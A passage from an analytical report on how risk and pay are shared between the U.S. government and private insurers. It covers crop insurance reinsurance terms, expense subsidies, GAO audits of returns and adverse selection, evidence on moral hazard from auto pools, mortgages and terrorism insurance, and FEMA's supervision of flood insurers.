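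The quota share had been 5 percent. RMA first proposed raising it to 10 percent, then to 7.5, and settled on 6.5, with 1.5 points going back to companies in underserved states. In a profitable year, the government therefore still keeps 5 percent of the industry's gains. The industry had called the quota share a tax on its gains. That is a fair description when companies expect gains in most years, but unlike a tax collector, the government also pays its part of any loss.

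The companies now bear more of the ordinary losses than they did in the mid-1990s. At that time, they paid 30 percent of losses between loss ratios of 100 and 160 percent, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. They now pay 65 percent in Group 1.

The terms for sharing risk seem to have changed little since 2011. The law lets the government renegotiate the SRA's financial terms once every five years. In 2015 Congress ordered it to do so by the end of 2016 and to cap the industry's target return, but repealed the order before it had any effect, according to the statute's notes on govinfo. The changes the Risk Management Agency listed for the 2026 and 2027 agreements concern expense subsidies, not the division of gains and losses.

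### Passing the retained share to private reinsurers

The SRA sets no limit on how much of the risk remaining after these steps a company can pass to private reinsurers. The company must tell the Corporation in writing about every reinsurance arrangement, and the arrangements normally have to meet NAIC's reinsurance standards.

In the Iowa example, the company loses $64.5 million at a loss ratio of 250 percent. If a reinsurer takes half of the company's gains and losses, the company's own loss falls to about $32.3 million. At a loss ratio of 120 percent, $10 million in claims due to the company's carelessness would then cost it about $3 million instead of $6.1 million.

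Another kind of reinsurance pays only after losses reach an agreed amount. Suppose the company bears the first $20 million and the reinsurer pays everything above that. In the 250 percent year, the reinsurer would pay $44.5 million. Once the company had lost $20 million, careless adjusting would cost it nothing more that year, even though its retained share under the SRA had not changed. The company would probably pay a fixed premium for this protection, which would reduce its profit in good years.

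The capital rule makes private reinsurance more attractive because the Corporation subtracts it when calculating a company's maximum possible loss. In the Iowa example, reinsuring half the risk would cut the required surplus from $175.8 million to $87.9 million. A company with limited capital could use this reinsurance to sell about twice as many policies.

There is no good public figure for how much risk the companies pass on to private reinsurers. Taxpayers for Common Sense's retention figures of 77 to 80 percent describe what companies kept under the SRA, before any private reinsurance. The companies therefore carried at most that share of the risk, and possibly much less.

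The name on a farmer's policy can be misleading too. The SRA allows a separate "policy issuing company" to issue policies for a crop insurer and pass all of the premiums and losses to that insurer. The issuing company then has no money at stake unless it takes some of the risk back through reinsurance. Conversely, a crop insurer may buy reinsurance from a company in its own corporate group, so that its accounts show less risk but the group's owners still bear the loss.

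Private reinsurance does not necessarily remove the pressure to be careful. A reinsurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it the following year, whereas the Corporation offers every company the same terms. But a reinsurer that looked only at yearly results could easily miss carelessness, because a single drought can change a company's loss ratio far more than careless adjusters can. It would need to inspect the company's claim files to know whether the adjusters were doing their jobs.

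## What crop insurers are paid and whether it is too much

The government pays crop insurers an administrative and operating subsidy, or expense subsidy, for selling and servicing policies, and underwriting gains for taking risk. Together these came to $36.6 billion from 2011 through 2022, or about $3 billion a year, according to GAO's *Crop Insurance* (2023). That was about a third of the program's cost to the government. GAO has found in audits since 1997 that the companies receive more than they need. The companies reply that the expense subsidy doesn't cover their costs and that they need the gains to get through droughts.

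### An expense subsidy that follows crop prices

The government sets the expense subsidy as a percentage of premium, whatever the company spends. The current contract, the USDA Risk Management Agency's *2027 SRA* (2026), sets the rate at 18.5 percent for the most common policies, which protect a farmer's revenue against poor harvests and falling prices, and at 21.9 percent for most others.

Premiums depend on the value of the crop, so the company's subsidy rises with crop prices. Suppose a farmer insures 100,000 bushels of corn and the premium is 8 percent of their value. At $4 a bushel, the premium is $32,000 and the company's subsidy is $5,920. At $6, the premium is $48,000 and the subsidy is $8,880, although the company handles the same application and inspects the same fields.

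This happened across the country between 2006 and 2008, when the prices of corn, soybeans and wheat rose sharply. Expense subsidies went from about $960 million to about $2 billion a year, according to GAO's *Crop Insurance* (2017). The average subsidy per policy rose from $418 in 2000 to $834 in 2006 and $1,756 in 2008.

RMA responded in the 2011 agreement by capping total subsidies for the most common types of policy at 61.5 percent of the companies' 2008 subsidies, adjusted for inflation. When the total calculated from the percentages exceeds the cap, RMA cuts every payment the cap covers by the same factor. In 2011 the calculated total was $2.12 billion and the cap was $1.22 billion, so companies received 58 percent of the usual amount. For the corn policy at $6 a bushel, the company would receive $5,150 instead of $8,880. From 2011 through 2015, the average subsidy per policy stayed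 between $1,139 and $1,189.

But the cap also means that a rise in corn prices can reduce the payment for insuring almonds. For an almond policy with a $20,000 premium, an insurer would receive $4,380 at the full 21.9 percent, $3,285 under the 2015 factor of 75 percent, and $2,540 under the 2011 factor. GAO found that the average subsidy for almond policies fell 42 percent in 2011 and rose 75 percent in 2014, partly because of changes in the factor.

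RMA had first proposed calculating the subsidy for seven major crops from fixed reference prices, which would have dealt with price spikes more directly. The companies objected that this ignored price volatility, which also raises premiums, and RMA dropped the idea.

The cap doesn't cover livestock policies or policies that pay out based on area-wide results. By 2022 the total expense subsidy was $2.2 billion, about $900 million above the cap. GAO found in its 2023 update that the 14 largest policies each earned the companies more than $1 million in expense subsidy. Two of them, one for a dairy and one for pasture, earned more than $3 million each. The 10,000 smallest policies earned about $75,000 in total, an average of $7.50 each. The largest policies probably take more work than the smallest, but not 400,000 times as much. Companies must accept small farmers, but they have little financial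 reason to look for them.

### The 1997 audit

The best evidence on the cost of delivering crop insurance is nearly thirty years old. GAO's *Crop Insurance* (1997) examined nine companies that sold about 85 percent of privately delivered federal crop insurance in 1994 and 1995. The government paid these companies $580.2 million for expenses, at 31 percent of premium, and they reported spending $542.3 million.

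About $43 million of the reported spending was not reasonably related to selling or servicing policies. It included lobbying, bonuses tied to profits, and payments to executives of an acquired company not to start a competitor. Without these items, the companies' costs were about 27 percent of premium. The auditors also objected to spending on country club memberships, fishing trips and sky boxes at sports events, but could not fully measure the excess. Higher crop prices had since raised the companies' income, so GAO thought the government could cut the rate by another three percentage points, to about 24 percent.

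The audit also compared the companies with the Department of Agriculture's local offices, which sold basic catastrophic policies at the time. Selling and servicing the policies cost about the same either way, but the companies also received about $45 million in underwriting gains in 1995, which made private delivery more expensive that year. In a bad year, the companies would have shared the losses. Congress ended the department's sales of these policies in areas with enough private companies.

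The industry complained that the auditors had ignored the quality of service. The auditors did leave it out, because they understood Congress to be asking mainly about cost. The audit therefore does not establish whether farmers would have received worse service at 27 percent.

Today's percentages are lower than those in the audit, but they apply to premiums that grew from about $1.5 billion in 1995 to $18.8 billion in 2026.

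### Estimating a reasonable return

Underwriting gains are harder to judge than expenses, because a company earns them by putting its capital at risk. RMA negotiated the 2011 agreement with a target return of 14.5 percent, or an average gain of $14.50 a year for every $100 of premium a company retains. RMA relied on a study by the consulting firm Milliman, which estimated that 12.8 percent would have been a reasonable return from 1989 through 2008, when the companies actually earned 17.1 percent.

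GAO updated Milliman's estimate in 2017 for the years 2009 through 2015. It used two standard models and data on publicly traded property and casualty insurers:

- **The capital asset pricing model** starts with the return on a safe investment, such as Treasury securities, and adds compensation for risk. The formula is: reasonable return = safe return + β × the extra return investors expect from the stock market. β measures how strongly the insurers' shares move with the market.
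- **The discounted cash flow model** finds the rate of return at which the dividends and gains that investors expect are worth today's share price.

The first model gave 9.7 percent and the second 9.6 percent, and GAO used 9.6 percent as the average. Reasonable returns had fallen largely because interest rates had. The companies retained $7.42 billion of premium in 2015, so reducing the target from 14.5 to 9.6 percent would have saved the government:

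4.9% × $7.42 billion = $364 million a year

With the 20-year average of 11 percent instead, the saving would have been $259 million. Cutting the companies' retained share of premiums by five percentage points could have saved up to $100 million more. GAO argued that the companies no longer needed such a large stake to make them careful, because RMA had become better at finding suspicious claims.

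A weakness of this comparison is that the target is a return on premium, but the models estimate a return on equity, the owners' capital in the company. The two are equal only if a company holds a dollar of capital for every dollar of retained premium. That was roughly true from 2005 through 2009, but the capital a company needs depends on where it sells and how much private reinsurance it buys.

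In the earlier Iowa example, a company with $100 million of fully retained premium needed $175.8 million of surplus before private reinsurance. A 14.5 percent return on its premium would be about 8 percent of that surplus. For the same business in Texas, the company would need about $96 million of surplus, and the same return would be about 15 percent of it. In its 2023 update, GAO suggested that crop insurers probably hold less capital than they retain in premium, which would make their returns higher than its figures show, but it had no current data to test this.

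### Returns in good and bad years

The 2023 update covers the first 12 years of the 2011 terms. The table shows its figures for the two kinds of pay, along with each year's return, calculated from the gains and retained premiums.

| Year | Expense subsidy ($ billion) | Underwriting gain or loss ($ billion) | Return on retained premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.36 | +1.70 | 17.8% |
| 2012 | 1.40 | -1.32 | -15.3% |
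| 2013 | 1.40 | +0.64 | 6.9% |
| 2014 | 1.38 | +1.04 | 13.1% |
| 2015 | 1.43 | +1.81 | 24.5% |
| 2016 | 1.45 | +2.61 | 34.6% |
| 2017 | 1.48 | +2.61 | 31.4% |
| 2018 | 1.54 | +2.12 | 26.7% |
| 2019 | 1.58 | +0.51 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 1.68 | +1.32 | 15.7% |
| 2021 | 1.88 | +2.67 | 23.9% |
| 2022 | 2.22 | +1.49 | 9.9% |

The companies had gains in 11 of the 12 years. In 2012 their drought losses used up nearly all of the expense subsidy, leaving them a net $73 million from the government before they paid their costs.

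GAO put the average return at 16.8 percent, compared with a market-based return of 10.2 percent. The 16.8 percent figure seems too high. The update lists the 2020 return as 22.1 percent, but a gain of $1.32 billion on $8.40 billion of retained premium is 15.7 percent. The average also weights every year equally, although premiums were much larger in some years than in others. Dividing total gains of $17.21 billion by total retained premium of $109.58 billion gives a return of 15.7 percent for the whole period.

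This lowers the projected savings. The update estimated that cutting returns to 10.2 percent would save about $720 million a year from 2024 through 2033. The same calculation starting from 15.7 percent gives about $600 million. The saving from cutting returns to the 14.5 percent target falls from $251 million to about $130 million.

Even with these corrections, the companies earned about one and a half times the market-based return. A new target would probably have to be higher than 10.2 percent, because interest rates have risen. The market-based return for 2022 alone was 11.5 percent, which is still three points below the present target.

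The update stops at 2022. AM Best's *Best’s Market Segment Report* (2025) said that underwriting results had since improved significantly with better growing conditions, although premiums had fallen from a peak of $21.5 billion in 2022 to $18.9 billion in 2024.

### Why RMA can't negotiate a cut

The 2014 farm bill prevents RMA from saving money by giving the companies a smaller share of gains or a larger share of losses. A renegotiated agreement cannot reduce the companies' total expected underwriting gains or provide less in expense subsidies than the previous agreement would have. If RMA does find savings, it has to return them to the companies through higher underwriting gains or subsidies.

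Some members of Congress wanted to make any cuts themselves, so they could count the savings toward the deficit or new legislation. They could also point out that the 2011 agreement had already cut crop insurance. The Office of Management and Budget had estimated that it would save about $6 billion over ten years.

In late 2015, Congress passed a cut that would have lowered the target return to 8.9 percent, then quickly repealed it. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the cut to save about $3 billion over ten years.

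GAO asked Congress in 2017 to consider repealing the 2014 clause and telling RMA to bring the target return into line with the market. It repeated its advice on the clause in 2023. GAO reports that Congress had not acted as of February 2026. RMA can still change how it divides gains and losses among companies or states, but it has little reason to begin a difficult negotiation that cannot save any money.

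### The 2025 increase

Congress has since raised the companies' pay. *Section 10503* (2025), part of the July 2025 budget law, changed the expense subsidy in three ways, starting with the 2026 reinsurance year.

The first is a yearly increase for inflation. RMA had left the inflation factor in the cap at 1.0509 since 2015, and the 2027 contract raises it to 1.1085. Based on the figure for 2008 subsidies that RMA gave the Congressional Research Service, this raises the cap 5.5 percent, from $1.283 billion to about $1.354 billion. Consumer prices have risen much more than that since 2015.

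The law also guarantees companies at least 17 percent of premium for specialty crops such as fruit and vegetables, and RMA may not pay for this by cutting the subsidy on other crops. On the $20,000 almond policy, a company would now receive at least $3,400, even if high corn prices pushed the factor back down to 58 percent.

Under the third change, insurers receive an extra 6 percent of premium in any state where claims exceed 120 percent of premiums, to cover the cost of adjusting so many losses. Catastrophic and area policies don't qualify. This payment is in addition to the 1.15 percent the contract already provided for bad years.

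This payment may be generous for the riskiest policies. Suppose Iowa has a loss ratio of 150 percent and a company has $100 million of qualifying premium there. The company receives an extra $6 million. If the policies are in the Commercial Fund and the company has kept all of that business, it loses $30.4 million on them. If they are in the Assigned Risk Fund, it loses only $0.7 million, so the $6 million is more than eight times its underwriting loss. The company has to pay for many more inspections in such a year, but nobody has published figures showing that they cost an extra 6 percent of premium.

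The Risk Management Agency wrote the changes into the 2026 and 2027 contracts by amendment rather than renegotiation. Under the law, the inflation and specialty-crop provisions do not count as a renegotiation. In the contract, the companies also promise not to sue over the expense terms, which they had disputed with the government before signing. They must get the same promise from their agents.

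None of this separates the subsidy from crop prices, which GAO recommended doing in 2017. In April 2025, GAO still listed that recommendation as open and was reviewing the department's response.

### The companies' case

The companies' first argument is that a few good years prove little in a business with occasional disasters. The choice of years does matter. Their return averaged only 9.4 percent from 2011 through 2015, which included the 2012 drought. Twelve years is a better test, but that period includes only one year with an overall loss. A second such drought would have lowered the average by several percentage points.

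The companies also argued that the government had let inflation erode the expense subsidy. Korin (2023), the president of the insurer NAU Country, told a Senate subcommittee that payments had stagnated since 2015 despite significant wage inflation. The companies said RMA already had the power to adjust the cap and was refusing to use it, according to Agri-Pulse's *Crop insurance industry appeals for pay increase citing specialty crop squeeze*. The 2025 law largely addressed this complaint for future years but did not compensate the companies for the previous decade.

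Specialty crops were probably the companies' best example. Their prices had not risen like those of corn and wheat, but the cap still reduced their subsidies. Members of Congress wrote in a letter, reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Reps Cammack Soto lead bipartisan letter to House Appropriations Committee seeking relief*, that expense funding for these crops would be nearly 40 percent lower than in 2020. Companies cannot drop only these crops, so they may give specialty growers worse service or leave a state altogether. The 17 percent minimum addresses this problem without raising the subsidy for every crop.

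The industry warned GAO that lower returns could make companies stop selling in some states. The number of companies fell from 22 in 1994 to 16 in 2017 and 13 in 2022. It rose to 14 when one joined in 2023 (Meador 2023, *Jason Meador Testimony*), but was down to 12 by 2025 (Hoch 2025, *Dalynn Hoch Testimony*). A producer organization and a policy institute told GAO that the program would still be profitable at lower returns and that some consolidation would not matter to farmers.

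### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Audited costs would be most useful for judging the expense subsidy. The companies report their expenses to RMA every year, but nobody has to audit the reports and RMA does not publish them. Industry-commissioned studies found that expenses exceeded the subsidy every year from 1998 through 2015, but the consultants relied partly on a survey of the companies and did not audit the answers. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2018 that the public data could not show whether the subsidy was too high or too low. It suggested that Congress could require the companies to certify their expenses or have them audited independently.

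An audit would also have to separate necessary costs from the cost of competing for profitable business. In 2020 and 2021, the companies spent more than 90 percent of their expense subsidies on agents' commissions, according to GAO. As in the flood program, companies compete by paying agents more. Commissions tend to be highest in the states with the largest underwriting gains. High gains may therefore cause part of the reported shortfall, and commissions would probably fall if the gains did.

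The contract limits this competition. A company's commissions in a state normally cannot exceed 80 percent of its expense subsidy there, or 100 percent if it has enough underwriting gains to cover the difference. The extra payments for bad years don't raise either limit.

Companies' entry and exit would be good evidence on whether total pay is adequate, but counting companies is not enough. An exit suggests that pay is too low if the company closed because it was losing money, but it may suggest the opposite if a competitor bought the company. RMA would need to know why each company left, who took over its policies, and whether farmers in any state or county had trouble finding another insurer.

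The prices buyers pay for crop insurers could help distinguish these cases. A buyer that pays much more than a company's net assets presumably expects good returns. Some of the price may be for the company's relationships with agents, but those are valuable mainly because they bring in profitable policies. According to GAO, a reinsurer that bought a crop insurer in 2016 cited low capital requirements as one attraction. If companies regularly sold for little more than their net assets, the industry's claim that returns are only just adequate would be much more convincing.

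## Whether insurers take more care when their own money is at stake

Supporters of making insurers pay part of the losses usually argue that insurers will then check applications and claims more carefully. Taxpayers for Common Sense repeated this argument in its paper on crop insurance, but wrote that little empirical work had tested whether sharing risk leads companies to curb fraud and abuse. There is much better evidence that insurers with money at stake try to pass their bad risks to the government.

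A company can save about as much by sorting policies as by checking them. In the earlier Iowa example, a farm with a premium of $10,000 and expected claims of $13,000 cost the company about $2,100 in a fully retained Commercial Fund. Suppose the extra $3,000 comes from an inflated yield history. If the company checks and corrects the history, it saves $2,100 and the government saves $900. If the company instead moves the policy to the Assigned Risk Fund without visiting the farm, its cost falls to $42 and the government's rises from $900 to $2,958. After that, correcting the history would save the company only $42.

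### A simulated insurer that watches the Pacific

The government sets crop premium rates well before companies choose a fund for each policy, sometimes by two years. Ker and McGowan (2000), in *Weather-Based Adverse Selection and the U.S. Crop Insurance Program*, estimated what a company could gain from weather news that arrives in between. They studied winter wheat in Texas, where farmers must buy coverage by September 30. La Niña, a periodic cooling of the equatorial Pacific, tends to make Texas warm and dry, which hurts the crop.

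For 55 counties and each year from 1978 through 1997, they made two estimates of the expected claims on a policy. The first used only past yields, as the government's rates did. The second also used Pacific temperatures from July to September, which a company would have known before deciding which policies to keep. The simulated company kept a policy if the second estimate was below the government's price and passed it on otherwise.

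In Coleman County in 1989, a La Niña year, a policy at 70 percent coverage guaranteed the farmer 14.54 bushels an acre. The two estimates of its cost, in bushels an acre, were:

Government: 16.9% chance of a loss × 3.39 average shortfall = 0.57

Company: 92.1% chance of a loss × 3.94 average shortfall = 3.63

The government would have sold the policy for less than a sixth of what the company expected it to cost.

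In a version where the company could keep whole policies or pass them to the government, it kept 86 percent of those at 70 percent coverage. The loss ratio was 114 percent for all the policies, 92 percent for those the company kept and 259 percent for those it passed to the government. None of 1,000 random selections of about the same size did as well for the company. The company also gained from the weather data when Ker and McGowan applied the more complicated terms of the 1998 SRA.

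This was a simulation using county average yields, so it shows only what companies could have done. In practice, companies seem to have made little use of the weather.

### How real companies chose

*Private Crop Insurers and the Reinsurance Fund Allocation Decision* (Coble, Dismukes and Glauber, 2005), a conference paper that later became a journal article, examines the choices insurers actually made. It uses government records of more than 2 million corn, soybean, wheat and cotton policies that 17 companies sold between 1998 and 2003.

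The companies kept a policy in the same category as the year before 89 percent of the time. Early weather should best predict claims for prevented planting or replanting, but less than 20 percent of those claims were on policies in the Assigned Risk Fund. That is close to the fund's share of all premiums, about 18 percent, so the companies showed little sign of foreseeing these losses.

The companies relied more on each farm's record. Over the previous four years, the average policy in the Assigned Risk Fund had a loss ratio 1.25 times that of its county, compared with 0.75 times for other policies. Companies were also more likely to place a farm in the fund if it had few years of yield records or a high level of coverage. Other things being equal, they tended to keep farms with low yields, apparently because the government's rates were too high for those farms' risk. They were comparing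 the risk with the price, as an ordinary underwriter would.

Insurers successfully identified the riskier policies. From 2001 through 2003, the policies they placed in the Assigned Risk Fund had $711 million of claims on $593 million of premiums, a loss ratio of 120 percent, compared with 85 percent for the rest.

To see how much skill this took, Coble and colleagues compared the companies' choices with two formulas, using a simplified version of the 1998 contract. Under the first, a company would pass on policies from the counties with the worst past losses. The second predicted each policy's loss ratio from its characteristics.

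| How policies were chosen, 2001–2003 | Premium passed on | Companies' underwriting gain |
|---|---|---|
| County loss history | 18% | $290.9 million |
| The companies' own choices | 18% | $311.3 million |
| Forecast for each policy | 26% | $320.9 million |

The companies' judgment was worth about $20 million more than the crude county rule over three years, but the forecast did slightly better than the companies. The comparison may slightly overstate how well the formulas did, because the researchers searched for the cutoff that produced the highest gains. Even so, the forecast used records the government already had, so a good statistician at RMA could apparently have identified the bad risks about as well as the companies did.

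### Whether the choices revealed anything new

One argument for using private insurers is that they know things about farmers that the government doesn't. Ker and Ergün (2004), in *On the Revelation of Private Information in the U.S. Crop Insurance Program*, looked for evidence of this knowledge in the companies' fund choices. They tried to predict which of 7,602 combinations of crop, county and year from 1998 through 2001 would make an underwriting profit. They fitted their models on half the data and tested them on the other half.

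A model using only public information correctly predicted profit or loss 77.84 percent of the time. Adding the companies' fund choices raised this to 79.63 percent, a small but statistically significant improvement. About 78.2 percent of the combinations in the test half were profitable, so guessing "profit" every time would have beaten the first model and come within 1.5 percentage points of the second. The data combined all the companies and all the farms in a county, which probably hid some of what individual companies knew.

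Ker and Ergün also reviewed how RMA set its rates and found that it ignored the insurers' fund choices. The insurers' knowledge therefore helped them avoid losses but did not make the next year's prices more accurate. Ker and Ergün questioned whether the government should share underwriting gains with insurers on these terms.

### What the loss ratios can't separate

The difference between the funds has lasted. The averages below come from yearly figures in the Taxpayers for Common Sense paper. They give each year equal weight and leave out the former Developmental Fund.

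| Years | Assigned Risk Fund | Commercial Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2000 | 137% | 93% |
| 2001–2010 | 113% | 67% |
| 2011–2015 | 124% | 95% |
| All 24 years | 124% | 83% |

The Commercial Fund had the higher loss ratio only in 1993 and 2012.

In 2022, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) still described the program as one that "allows for adverse selection by insurers". According to its report, excerpted in InsuranceNewsNet's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* (2022), companies received $18.1 billion of the $20.8 billion in net underwriting gains from 2010 through 2021. Sorting explains only part of the companies' share, because the contract's terms for dividing gains and losses also favor them in most states.

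These figures provide almost no evidence of how carefully companies check claims. The Assigned Risk Fund's loss ratio would rise if companies took less care with claims whose cost they had mostly passed on to the government, but it would also be high if they put the worst farms there and treated every claim alike. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare similar policies on which the company had different amounts at stake.

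### Automobile pools

State automobile pools come closer to that comparison, because the same company handles claims it pays itself and claims whose cost it shares with the rest of the industry. In Massachusetts, insurers could cede policies they did not want to a pool called Commonwealth Automobile Reinsurers. The insurer that ceded a policy, known as a servicing carrier, still handled the claims.

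A pool's loss ratio is no better a measure of insurers' care than a crop fund's. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that the plans for drivers whom ordinary insurers would not cover had a loss ratio of 146 percent in 2001, 75 percent higher than the ratio for private automobile insurance as a whole. But these drivers were riskier, and New York's rates were clearly too low, according to the industry study behind the figures.

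The people overseeing the Massachusetts pool did worry about insurers' effort. At a hearing in the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's 2005 case *Commonwealth Automobile Reinsurers Proposed Changes to the Performance Standards*, a witness said that the structure of the state's market motivated companies to handle ceded claims differently from their own. There was also a complaint that the proposed standards did too little to monitor the quality of claims work or measure the results.

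State law requires the pool, Commonwealth Automobile Reinsurers (CAR), to set standards that help carriers resist inflated and fraudulent claims, according to CAR's *Performance Standards for the Handling and Payment of Commercial Claims* (2011). Under the *CAR Rules of Operation* (2014), a carrier must audit its pool claims to the same standard as its own. In its commercial program, CAR also draws a random sample of each carrier's claims and tests for a statistically significant difference between the pool claims and the carrier's own. CAR's 2016 standards for commercial claims have a separate section on this difference.

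This is the right comparison, and the pool presumably makes it because it thinks retained losses may matter. But the rules are evidence of what regulators feared, not of whether carriers paid more on ceded claims or how much more.

### A disputed test from mortgage lending

The best-known test of whether firms take more care when their own money is at stake comes from mortgages. In securitization, a lender sells its loans to investors as securities, so the investors bear most of the loss if borrowers default. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and colleagues, 2010) studied subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit.

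The test used a lending-market rule of thumb that made a loan easier to securitize if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are nearly identical, so the two groups should default at about the same rate if lenders screen them equally well. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's income, those just above the line defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often than those just below it, even though the borrowers had slightly better scores. The pattern appeared where a lender's own inquiries mattered most, which is consistent with lenders making fewer inquiries when they expected to sell the loan.

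Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argued instead that lenders had adopted 620 as a cutoff for their own screening, following guidelines from the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In their data, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at the cutoff, but the share of loans that lenders securitized did not. If they are right, lenders screened applicants below 620 more carefully whether or not they planned to keep the loan. The jump in defaults would then show that careful screening reduces defaults, but not that selling loans makes lenders careless.

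The objection is serious because the test works only if nothing else changes at 620. The general idea of moral hazard may still be correct, but this study is weaker evidence for it than its fame suggests.

A similar test may be possible in crop insurance, because the contract's terms change at some state borders. Suppose a company keeps all of its Commercial Fund business in Iowa and Missouri. When a state's loss ratio is between 100 and 160 percent, the company pays 65 percent of an additional loss in Iowa and 42.5 percent in Missouri, before the quota share. When the loss ratio is between 65 and 100 percent, the company's gain falls by 75 percent of an additional loss in Iowa and 97.5 percent in Missouri.

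If having money at stake makes companies more careful, they should be stricter on the Iowa side in bad years and on the Missouri side in good years. Few other explanations would predict that reversal on neighboring farms with similar soil and weather. RMA should already have the claim records needed to test this. The test would work only if companies could tell during the season roughly how the year would turn out.

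### Terrorism insurance

Insurers have more of their own money at stake in a disaster under the federal terrorism program than under the federal crop program. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, reinsurers almost stopped covering terrorism, and insurers left to bear the whole risk sharply reduced the cover they sold. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers but lets them set the terms. The government backs them against very large losses.

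Under the terms CBO described in 2022, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance that the act covers. It then pays 20 percent of any further losses. For example, an insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $500 million of terrorism losses would pay:

$200 million + 20% × $300 million = $260 million

The government would pay the other $240 million. If the insurer carelessly approved another $10 million in claims, it would bear $2 million of that, or all of it if its losses were still below the deductible. Once losses across the industry reached $100 billion, neither the insurer nor the government would owe anything more.

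The industry's share also depends on how widely the losses are spread. In CBO's examples of attacks causing $50.4 billion in insured losses, insurers would pay $19.2 billion if the losses fell on a small group of them and $37.1 billion if they fell on many. The law requires the Treasury to recover some of its spending through a surcharge on commercial policyholders, including those with no terrorism cover. An insurer that overpaid claims would therefore pass part of the cost to other insurers' customers.

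*A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* (Collier, Keys and Mulder, 2026) argues that such copayments align insurers' incentives with the government's. This is plausible, but the program has never paid a claim, so nobody can compare careful and careless insurers under it. Britain's terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, would be better to study because its members also bear the first part of each loss and it has paid £1.25 billion in claims from 17 attacks. Collier and colleagues describe Pool Re's design favorably but do not test how well its members handled those claims.

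The American terrorism insurance program provides some evidence on whether insurers will accept a larger share of losses. Congress raised their deductibles and copayments over successive renewals, and about 90 percent of firms still bought terrorism cover by CBO's count. By then, insurers had more capital and better models of the risk. They also paid nothing in advance for the government's protection, so this does not show that they would accept the same share in a program that charged full price.

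When insurers can choose how much risk to keep, the price of passing it on affects their choice. Florida's public hurricane reinsurer lets them pass on 45, 75 or 90 percent of a layer of losses, and companies with 96 percent of the state's premiums choose 90 percent. The reinsurer charges no profit margin, so this is usually a good deal. Crop insurers, by contrast, keep far more risk than their contract requires because they expect to profit from it. A government that wants an insurer to have money at stake may therefore have to require the insurer to keep some of the risk, or pay it to do so.

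### Other reasons to be careful

Insurers also have reasons to do good work that don't depend on who pays the claim. A customer who has to fight a WYO company over a flood claim may take her homeowners insurance elsewhere. But customers rarely leave because an insurer overpaid them, so an insurer's desire for a good reputation protects homeowners and farmers against delay and unfair denials better than it protects the government against inflated claims.

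An insurer's reputation with whoever bears the loss would be more useful to the government. An investor who buys bad mortgages can stop buying from that lender, but the government gives a crop insurer the same terms whether or not it is known for accuracy.

Repeat business complicates the Massachusetts comparison too. An insurer keeps the drivers it wants as customers next year, and most of those it cedes are drivers it would rather lose. If it handled the two groups' claims differently, the reason could be future premiums as much as present losses.

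Professional habits could hide the effect of a company's financial stake on how carefully it handles claims. An adjuster who has learned one way to measure a damaged field will probably use it on every field, and may not know which fund a farm is in. The company would then choose one level of training and supervision for all its adjusters, based on its average stake across both funds. Claims in the two funds would get equal care, even if the company would spend much less on checking claims once it had no money at risk. A comparison between funds would miss the effect, so researchers would also need to compare whole companies with different average stakes, or the same company before and after its contract changed.

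## How the agencies supervise the companies

Neither a fee nor a share of the losses reliably makes a company careful, so FEMA and RMA also have to check the companies' work. Both agencies have wide powers to do this, but GAO examined their use of these powers in the 2000s and found that many required checks had not happened. The agencies have since fixed some of the problems.

### FEMA's controls, from entry to expulsion

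FEMA first checks an insurer when it joins. Under FEMA's current Arrangement, a new or returning insurer submits a written request, an application and an operations plan. Every participating company submits a new plan each year, within 90 days of the contract's start. The plan has up to ten parts, on subjects such as marketing, customer service, data security and preparing for a catastrophe. None requires the company to explain how it makes sure its own staff pay ordinary claims correctly.

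The company uploads each transaction to FEMA's computer system within one business day and certifies its accounts every month. It must tell FEMA immediately if a rating firm lowers its financial strength rating.

FEMA's rulebook for supervising the companies, the Financial Control Plan, adds several kinds of inspection, described in GAO's *Financial Management* (2009). Independent accountants had to audit each company's flood accounts every two years. FEMA had to review each company's underwriting and claims work every three years, and reinspect some damaged buildings after a large flood. FEMA could also order an "audit for cause" if it suspected a serious problem.

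On paper, FEMA is in a very strong position. It can recover money a company owes by deducting it from what FEMA owes the company, even if the debt comes from an earlier year's contract or the company is insolvent. As a last resort, FEMA can cancel the Arrangement. The company and FEMA can take a factual dispute to arbitration, but the decision is binding only if FEMA approves it.

### How often FEMA used them

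The table shows what happened around the time of Hurricane Katrina, according to GAO.

| Check | Requirement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | every company, every two years | 5 of 94 companies for fiscal 2005–2006; 46 of 95 for 2006–2007 |
| Operational review | every company, every three years | 82 of 116 companies in fiscal 2005–2007 |
| State regulators' audits | FEMA considers the results | rarely or never |
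| Audit for cause | when certain warning signs appear | none since the late 1990s |
| Claim reinspection | some claims after large floods | 1.8 percent for Katrina, 3.6 percent for Rita, 5.0 percent for Wilma |

The hurricanes explain only some of the missed audits. FEMA excused some companies because they said they were overwhelmed by claims, but GAO found in 2007 that only 40 of 98 companies had completed an audit for fiscal 2001–2002, well before the storms.

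FEMA's payments to the companies rose from more than a third of premiums in fiscal 2004 to almost two-thirds in fiscal 2006. FEMA called the comparison with premiums misleading, because the cost of handling claims depends on losses, not premiums. It agreed, however, that it needed to supervise the audits better.

A FEMA official said the agency didn't insist on the audits because some companies were changing vendors, which would have made an audit unusually expensive, and because it had no sign of financial weaknesses at the companies without audits. The second reason is weak, because the audits were FEMA's main way of finding such weaknesses. The companies' expense allowance was supposed to cover the audits, but FEMA didn't ask for that money back from companies that skipped them. The official told GAO that the partnership depended on cooperation "without a constant exchange of dollars".

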